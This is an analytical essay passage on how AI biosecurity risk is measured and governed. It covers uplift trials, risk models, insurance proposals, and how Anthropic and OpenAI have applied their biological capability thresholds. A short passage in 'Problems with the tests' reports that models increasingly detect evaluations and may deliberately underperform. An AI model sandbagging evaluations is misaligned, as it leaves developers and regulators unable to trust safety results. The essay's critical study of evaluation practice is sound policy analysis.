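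Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, add actions to the scheme. For example, if an AI agent can turn a broad biological goal into a laboratory workflow, evaluators should check whether it can also order materials or send jobs to a remote laboratory. Its operators should then require human approval for such steps and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The paper also includes a trigger for a beneficial capability. If AI greatly shortens the time from detecting a pathogen to finding a candidate treatment, governments should arrange emergency partnerships in advance. Luhachack and colleagues state that their examples "do not establish validated thresholds" and list quantitative measures as future work.

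Choosing which datasets to watch requires predicting which ones will matter. A favorable blog post, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), is therefore only partly right to praise the strategy for relying on observable signs instead of speculation. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* supports the general choice of datasets, since it identifies a shortage of data on biological function as a current barrier to more capable models. The prediction could still prove wrong, for example if a model gained a dangerous ability without any of the listed data.

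### From a trial result to expected deaths

A threshold also needs a reason for its passing score. Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI supplies one by estimating how many deaths would follow if models crossed a particular line. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. In simplified form, the model is

expected deaths per year = A × L × (1 − O) × R × E × D.

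A is the number of people of a given type, L the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O the share who would be caught or stopped. R is the share of the rest who would try in a given year, E the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D the number of deaths if it does. Righetti adds up the results for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else.

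His main threshold has two conditions. A randomized trial must find that a model enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel must judge that models help produce satisfactory attack plans. If both hold and nobody adds protections, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave a median estimate of 8,000.

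The top of Righetti's range is about 250 times the bottom, so a government cannot use the model to decide exactly how much to spend. But the model allows a rough check on existing evidence. In the Active Site trial, the success rate with AI models was 1.4 points lower than without them. If the true gain had been 10 points, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of a result that low. Mid-2025 AI models therefore almost certainly fell short of the first condition for people like the participants, most of whom had not yet graduated, on harmless tasks that were probably easier than the real work.

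In the same model, Righetti puts the number of science and engineering graduates at about 20 million and assumes that 1 percent of them could already make such a virus. If AI raised that to 2 percent, another 200,000 people could make one. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, so a smaller trial could miss it.

### Tests hard enough to detect danger

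Most existing tests are rule-out tests, which become less useful as models improve. When a model passes one, testers write a harder one, and skeptics can reasonably say that the old test was too easy. If this continues, models could pass every existing test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify expensive action. Some people therefore argue that researchers should put less effort into proving today's models safe and more into building rule-in tests, which could show that a later model is dangerous.

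They propose starting from the most convincing test and compromising only where necessary. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI model and half with only the internet. Each participant would have a budget, a basic laboratory, several months and a large prize for success. Experts would supervise, and a trusted team working with law enforcement would handle any step too dangerous for volunteers. The Active Site trial came closer to this than any earlier study, though it supplied the laboratory and tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous process.

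Karnofsky proposes a similar idea, "limit evals," which are the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice within about a year. A model that passed one might still lack the dangerous ability, but no better test would be available to find out. He argues that people should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act. He also uses limit evals to design cheaper tests. Anyone can propose an easier task that a model would have to master first, and failing that task is evidence that the model would fail the limit eval.

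Even a realistic test needs an agreed passing score. Some people would find a 5 percent success rate alarming, while others would want to see 50 percent before they worried. If they choose the number after the trial, each side can pick one that supports its existing view. The post *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* complains that, despite many tests, no clean public measurement shows when models began to give novices real help.

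The skeptical paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls for tests with precise accounts of how harm would occur, clear controls, realistic conditions and analysis of the whole chain from information to release. The first three are reasonable to ask of a trial. No ethical trial can cover the last stages of the chain, so the whole-chain analysis has to come from models like Righetti's, which connect the stages partly with judgment.

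### Cheap predictors of uplift

A large trial can be out of date before its results appear. The Active Site trial took more than a year, while Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones, as *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio hopes to avoid waiting for new trials by using "correlates of uplift," results from cheap tests that predict what a trial would find. Vaccine researchers similarly use antibody levels to estimate protection without repeating a full trial. In a passage quoted in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Götting proposes recording in detail how participants use a model during a trial. Researchers would then match the points where the model helped or misled participants to benchmark questions on the same skills. If a later model did better on those questions, researchers could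 estimate its effect on novices without running another trial.

The later review of the Active Site notebooks suggests a first candidate, a benchmark of the planning step in DNA assembly, which might predict success in the laboratory. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory task with a model that scores much higher on it and see whether more novices succeed.

One trial can suggest a predictor, but validating it would take more than two, because many explanations would fit so few results. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so five would cost $9.5 million, after which each new benchmark run would be cheap. The prediction could still fail if developers trained their models on the benchmark, if a model performed worse under test than in use, or if models solved the planning problem but novices ran into a different obstacle. Researchers would therefore need to repeat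 the full trial occasionally and publish their predictions in advance.

### Forecasts before a trial

Defenders and skeptics can commit themselves by registering forecasts before a trial begins, as forecasters did for the Active Site trial. They could also register which policy they would each support after each possible result, and under what conditions they would call the trial unfair.

Simple arithmetic can expose a forecaster who has left no room to be wrong. Let B be someone's present belief that a danger is real, and q the chance they give to a positive trial. Let B₊ and B₋ be what they say they would believe after a positive or a negative result. If they are consistent,

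B = q × B₊ + (1 − q) × B₋.

Suppose a defender thinks the danger has a 40 percent chance of being real and a test has a 30 percent chance of coming back positive, and says that a positive result would raise their belief in the danger to 80 percent. A negative result must then lower it to about 23 percent. If they say their belief would stay at 40 percent after a negative result, they are planning to count only the evidence that supports them. A skeptic who would discount every positive result makes the same mistake.

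Registration might suit people who have not yet made up their minds. *Virologist Opinions* reports interviews in which virologists doubted that general AI models could help novices write detailed experimental plans, but many expected their views to develop and perhaps change. These virologists could write down now what would change their views. The method's main weakness is that inaccurate forecasters lose only some reputation, and people can avoid that risk by declining to take part.

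### Liability and compulsory insurance

The 2023 hackathon team proposed making developers who publish a model's weights liable for misuse that causes more than a set amount of damage, and requiring them to carry insurance. This adds a financial penalty for being wrong. One of the team's members expected good results in safety tests to make cover far cheaper. If so, the burden on developers would ease without a regulator having to decide anything.

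If a policy pays up to $10 billion and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at one in 1,000, the premium before expenses and profit would be $10 million a year. If the insurer lowered its estimate to one in 10,000 after a good trial, the premium would fall to $1 million. A skeptic who thought insurers were exaggerating the danger could invest in a company that offered cheaper cover, and would lose money if wrong.

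However, the price would reflect only the damage the policy covers. Karnofsky cites estimates that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, far more than most companies or insurers could pay. If an epidemic caused $1 trillion in damage, a one-in-1,000 annual chance would mean an expected loss of $1 billion a year, a hundred times the premium in the example. A developer could therefore buy full legal cover and still leave the public with nearly all the risk.

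Stuart Buck, an early critic of the hackathon, asked why AI companies should be liable when nobody holds Google or public research agencies liable for making similar information available. Legislators could address this objection by limiting liability to harm that the attacker could not have caused without the model. But courts would have to judge what the attacker could have done with a search engine, and insurers would have to guess what courts would decide. High premiums might reflect that legal uncertainty rather than evidence about the model.

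### Which complaints the proposals answer

Critics complain that people who defend the warnings give no dates, switch between present and future models, rely on studies that could only confirm the danger, and cite evidence that outsiders cannot check.

| Proposal | Complaint it answers | Complaint it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Switching models, because the same condition applies to every model | Secrecy, if developers run and judge their own tests |
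| National Academies' strategy | Switching models, in part, because it names early signs to watch for | One-sided evidence, because it sets no passing scores |
| GovAI's model | Secrecy, because anyone can change its published assumptions | Missing dates, because it does not predict when models will cross the line |
| Rule-in tests | One-sided evidence, if the test has a control group and a passing score | Missing dates, because a failed test says little about later models |
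| Correlates of uplift | Switching models, because they link old trials to new models | Secrecy, if the benchmark questions stay private |
| Registered forecasts | Missing dates and one-sided evidence | Secrecy, if outsiders cannot inspect the trial |
| Compulsory insurance | Switching models, because a policy covers a named model for a set period | Secrecy, if only the insurer sees the test results |

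Only registered forecasts fully answer the complaint about dates. The lack of a date may not matter for if-then commitments, because a developer that will act whenever a model crosses the threshold does not need to know when that will happen. It matters more for a government deciding whether to spend money on preparations this year. Secrecy is the hardest complaint to answer, and outside reviewers with access to the private tasks and results would help with nearly all of these proposals. The section "How developers' thresholds have worked as tests" examines how companies have handled secrecy.

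### Capability and attacks

All of these proposals except insurance and GovAI's model cover only capability. A trial can show that more people could do something, but not that any of them will. Karnofsky acknowledges a gap between passing tests in a controlled setting and increasing risk in the world. He adds that the risk also depends on other protections, such as controls on synthetic DNA. A threshold set in 2026 might therefore be too strict in 2030 if DNA suppliers had become much harder to deceive. Results from tests of those suppliers could be one of the grounds for relaxing the action tied to the threshold.

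GovAI's model includes motive, but the figure for it is one of the hardest to check. Righetti assumes that about three in 100 million capable science and engineering graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and that this share would double once AI crossed his threshold. He assumes the same doubling for people without such degrees. The doubling accounts for about half of the estimated increase in risk on his central figures, so a skeptic who accepted a trial showing that AI had made many more people capable, but rejected the doubling, would estimate roughly half the added deaths.

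The record of attacks is unlikely to settle that disagreement soon. Even if the yearly chance of an epidemic rose to the 1.05 percent estimated in Righetti's model, the chance of a decade without one would still be 90 percent, compared with 98.5 percent at his baseline.

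## How developers' thresholds have worked as tests

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. All three frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed.

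### The levels compared

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In its 2026 assessments, Anthropic called this capability CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") and used CB-2 for a more advanced capability concerning new kinds of weapon.

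OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. In *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, Jackson (2025) quotes the company's description of High as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training." Google DeepMind has an uplift level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Level | Who would get help | What the help would let them do |
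|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, later CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's CB-2 (since May 2026) | Well-funded teams of trained scientists | Develop and use a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI's High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a biological or chemical threat |
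| OpenAI's Critical | Experts | Create a new and highly dangerous threat |
| Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level (2025) | People with few resources | Cause mass casualties |

The lower levels are similar enough that evidence about one company's threshold is usually relevant to the others. None of these definitions specifies how much help is too much. Because "significantly" and "meaningful" are vague, each company can choose the passing score, even after seeing the results.

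### Claude Opus 4 and the acquisition trial

In early 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it began preparing them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. ASL-3 added software that screens conversations for help with biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it also added more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights.

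One of the tests behind this decision was a small uplift trial. Anthropic reasoned that a quiz could not show whether a model's knowledge was useful in practice, so it tested whether the model helped people with a task. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes two groups of 8 to 10 people. One had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards switched off. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before.

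In this trial, the internet group scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its cut-off for significant additional risk at five times that score. It did not publish the scale it used.

The small size of the groups is also a problem. Suppose nine people in the internet group average 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95 percent interval for the true average would run from about 10 to 40 percent. If the group with Claude averaged 60 percent, the improvement could be anything from 1.5-fold to sixfold, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 60 percent. These scores are invented, but any trial of this size would have trouble showing whether a model's improvement was above or below fivefold.

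Other evidence was mixed. The Stack reported that experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the acquisition process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons (Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

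Anthropic's formal position was more cautious. In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule that out. It therefore called the protections "precautionary and provisional."

Anthropic accepted reassuring evidence more readily one level up, at ASL-4. Its models scored clearly below the "rule-out" bar on four of six computational biology tasks. On the fifth, half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models exceeded the lower bound, and on the sixth a substantial number did. Anthropic discounted some high scores because models could find answers in published papers instead of working them out. It also had one expert question the model over two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one area, but judged the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was far from the ASL-4 threshold.

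Anthropic concluded that its models were still "substantially far away" from speeding up this kind of research. That may well have been right, but a task with leaked answers is uninformative, so discounting its high scores does not provide evidence of safety.

### OpenAI's High rating

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High. The forecast seemed to come true within a month. However, OpenAI both made the forecast and decided whether it had come true, and it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

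The test results explain the hesitation:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | No better than earlier models | Every model tested beat the human average of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols (108 questions) | Better than earlier models | Every model scored below the median expert, at 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | Every model beat 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates |

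None of these comparisons separates a High model from one below that level. Even GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High, beat the human average on the virology questions.

Hands-on assessments found a larger change. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it had the most potential to help graduate students and researchers moving between fields, but they also found errors that could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

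OpenAI justified the rating mainly by adding up small gains. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of small improvements could push a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because testers who compare each model only with the one before it may never see a difference large enough to act on, even if the models have improved a lot overall. But without a fixed threshold, the same argument would justify a High rating after any small improvement. Comparing every new model with the same earlier model would avoid both problems.

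OpenAI used nearly the same wording when it rated GPT-5 High in August 2025, again without definitive evidence (OpenAI). In December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices create severe biological harm, as Transformer reported. OpenAI has therefore used the phrase for models from before the first High rating and for one released five months after it. Either "on the cusp" covers a range wide enough to include several generations of models, or the phrase is little help in judging how close any one of them is.

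### From "cannot rule out" to "likely crossed"

By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a firmer reason for its protections. Transformer reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities," though it was still unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

The web page *CB Threat Models* summarizes Anthropic's conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed." Anthropic reached this conclusion partly because the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. CB-1 has essentially the same definition as the threshold Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, so the company had moved from not knowing whether a model met the condition to thinking that one probably did. Unlike the earlier statement, this one can be wrong. If people with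 science degrees who used Mythos Preview without safeguards did no better at realistic, harmless tasks than people who had only the internet, that would be strong evidence against it.

Some of the evidence comes from another written trial, on virology. *Section 2*, a companion page, lists average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68, about 2.5 times as high, for Mythos Preview working as an agent. If the highest possible score was 1, no model could have reached the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had used as a cut-off in 2025.

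People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their plans, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. This is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical failures may still not work. Someone who thinks CB-1 has been crossed has to argue that users could find and fix those failures, or that enough people would do much better than average. The automated tests add little evidence, since Mythos Preview's score of 57 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test was similar to or slightly better than those of earlier models.

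Anthropic judged in 2026 that its models had not reached CB-2, but it changed the definition during the year. In February, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined CB-2 as significant help for actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, CB-2 has meant that a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Under this definition, a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

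The new definition, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains, is harder to meet in one respect because a model must be able to replace a specialist, not just provide significant help. A model that halved an expert team's working time might meet the old requirement but not the new one. The definition is also easier to meet in another respect, because the weapon only needs to be as harmful as COVID-19; previously, it had to be far worse. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That understates the change, because a model could meet one definition and fail the other.

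The new wording is better suited to testing, though. It describes the team and the person the model would have to replace, and its fixed point of comparison is what the team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's argument about accumulating small gains had no fixed point of comparison. But Anthropic made the change after its models had become strong enough for the threshold to matter, and a critic can reasonably ask whether any of them would have met the old definition. Anthropic could answer by judging its next few models against both definitions.

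### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. This was a claim about the company's evidence at the time rather than about the model itself, so it would still have been true even if a perfect trial later showed that Opus 4 gave novices no help at all. It would have been false only if the evidence Anthropic had then was already good enough to exclude the danger, and outsiders have seen too little of that evidence to check.

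The wording confused even attentive readers. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The protections are the same, so users see no difference, but only a finding that the model has reached the threshold is a claim about danger. Journalists and officials can easily miss this distinction and report that a model has a dangerous capability when the developer said only that it could not rule one out.

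Developers act anyway because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible," even though he could not say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised this in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

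This gives a simpler version of the rule for acting before there is proof. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, K the cost of the protections and M the harm they would prevent if it is, protecting the model is worthwhile if

p > K / M.

If M is 100 times K, the company should act whenever p is above 1 percent. If p is 5 percent, the company should add protections even though they would prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20. So a later finding that one model was harmless would not show that the decision was a mistake.

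Skeptics object that this moves the burden of proof. In science, whoever claims an effect ordinarily has to demonstrate it, but here the developer has to demonstrate that there is no effect, which a small trial can hardly ever do. If ten people use a model and none succeeds at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 10 percent would take at least 29 people without a success, and ruling out 1 percent would take about 300. A company with weaker tests can therefore truthfully say more often that it cannot rule out danger.

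Anthropic made this shift openly. Its original policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 it instead began requiring "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below a threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. A company may hold itself to that standard, and Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost.

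Evidence that justifies a minor precaution may not justify a more burdensome one. Screening conversations occasionally inconveniences a legitimate biologist, and the company can switch the screening off. Withholding an open-weight model deprives every potential user of it, and a legal ban would bind developers who disagree about the risk. K is much larger for these two actions, so p has to be larger too, and "cannot rule out" gives no estimate of p. If a company stated a probability, others could judge which protections it justifies and, over time, score the company's record.

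Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about its own evidence. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity," where its models pass most of the quick tests but the results cannot show that the risk is high. Anthropic says its own uncertainty is a weak argument for others to act.

### Problems with the tests

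Some of that ambiguity comes from tests that have become too easy for the models. On Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, the models compared with Mythos Preview all scored between 0.79 and 1.00, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

The scoring method can affect a result as much as the choice of model. In a test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4's score rose to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is a good reason if the attacker is a novice, but ASL-4 was partly about help for experts, who might recognize some of the better answers. Readers can debate this choice only because Anthropic published both scores,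 and the private rubric for the acquisition trial prevents a similar debate there.

Other problems bias scores in a known direction. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while poor testing makes it look less capable. Anthropic (2026) has disclosed that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Transformer reported, and may then behave differently. If a model deliberately underperforms, a low score is no longer reassuring, but a high score is less affected because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. As models get better at detecting tests, developers will therefore find it harder to rule out danger, whether or not the danger has grown.

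Outsiders also have to take some claims about protections on trust. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that a claim by OpenAI to have met its own High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside." This concerns the "then" half of an if-then commitment. Even if everyone agreed that a model had crossed a threshold, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the company had done what it promised.

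### Thresholds that changed along the way

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, arguing that capabilities do not fall into neat levels and that the rule added needless complexity. The same revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), added a description of a more dangerous capability: substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programs. But Anthropic left the ASL-4 protections largely undefined, and Transformer noted that they were still largely undefined when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Outsiders therefore could not tell exactly which safeguards Anthropic had avoided when it said the model did not merit ASL-4 safeguards.

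Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For future levels, it replaces lists of required controls with a duty to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic gave two main reasons. It could not say in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and it might be unable to provide some of the stronger protections alone. It argued that the world might end up less safe if it paused while less careful companies continued.

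The second reason concerns competition, and both a skeptic and a defender of the warnings could accept it. The first does more to undermine the use of thresholds as tests, because a threshold can settle a dispute about future models only if both sides know beforehand what would count as crossing it. Anthropic acknowledges that under the new approach, developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

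The rewritten policy is less secretive than the old one. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how it reached its conclusions. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted and publish their assessment. When Anthropic announced the change, it said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots. A skeptical reviewer with full access could check whether an unpublished rubric was fair, which readers of a system card cannot do.

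### Whether a rating has ever come down

Anthropic's 2025 decision included the beginnings of a rule for relaxing its protections. Anthropic wrote that it "may remove or adjust" them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It did not specify what result would lead to that conclusion or set a date for deciding.

Anthropic's policy now promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections over time. That is reassuring for anyone who worries about misuse, but the policy no longer offers an obvious way to loosen the protections in response to evidence of harmlessness.

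The system cards and policy changelogs described above record no case of a company lowering a model's biological rating after reassuring evidence. The closest precedent concerns a different risk, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic had changed its mind about how dangerous the ability was, not about whether a model had it. Anthropic also released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in 2025, which shows that its process could still give a weaker model a lower rating.

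The Active Site trial, which Anthropic supported, was the best opportunity to reverse Opus 4's rating. It tested models from about the same time as Opus 4, without the usual filters, and they did not help more novices finish the core tasks. Anthropic called the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. That is a fair description, given how small the trial was. By then the company also had little practical reason to reconsider the rating, since it was already selling a better model. But if trials always finish after the next model is out, reassuring results will always arrive too late to change a rating.

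An absence of attacks cannot justify lowering a model's protections. If nobody uses a protected model to build a weapon, either the model could not have helped or the protections worked. Attempts that a company catches are more informative. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, two of which involved research to enhance dangerous viruses (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The company took these cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant research with possible military uses and were routinely getting around its access controls, but not as a sign that an attack aided by Claude was imminent.
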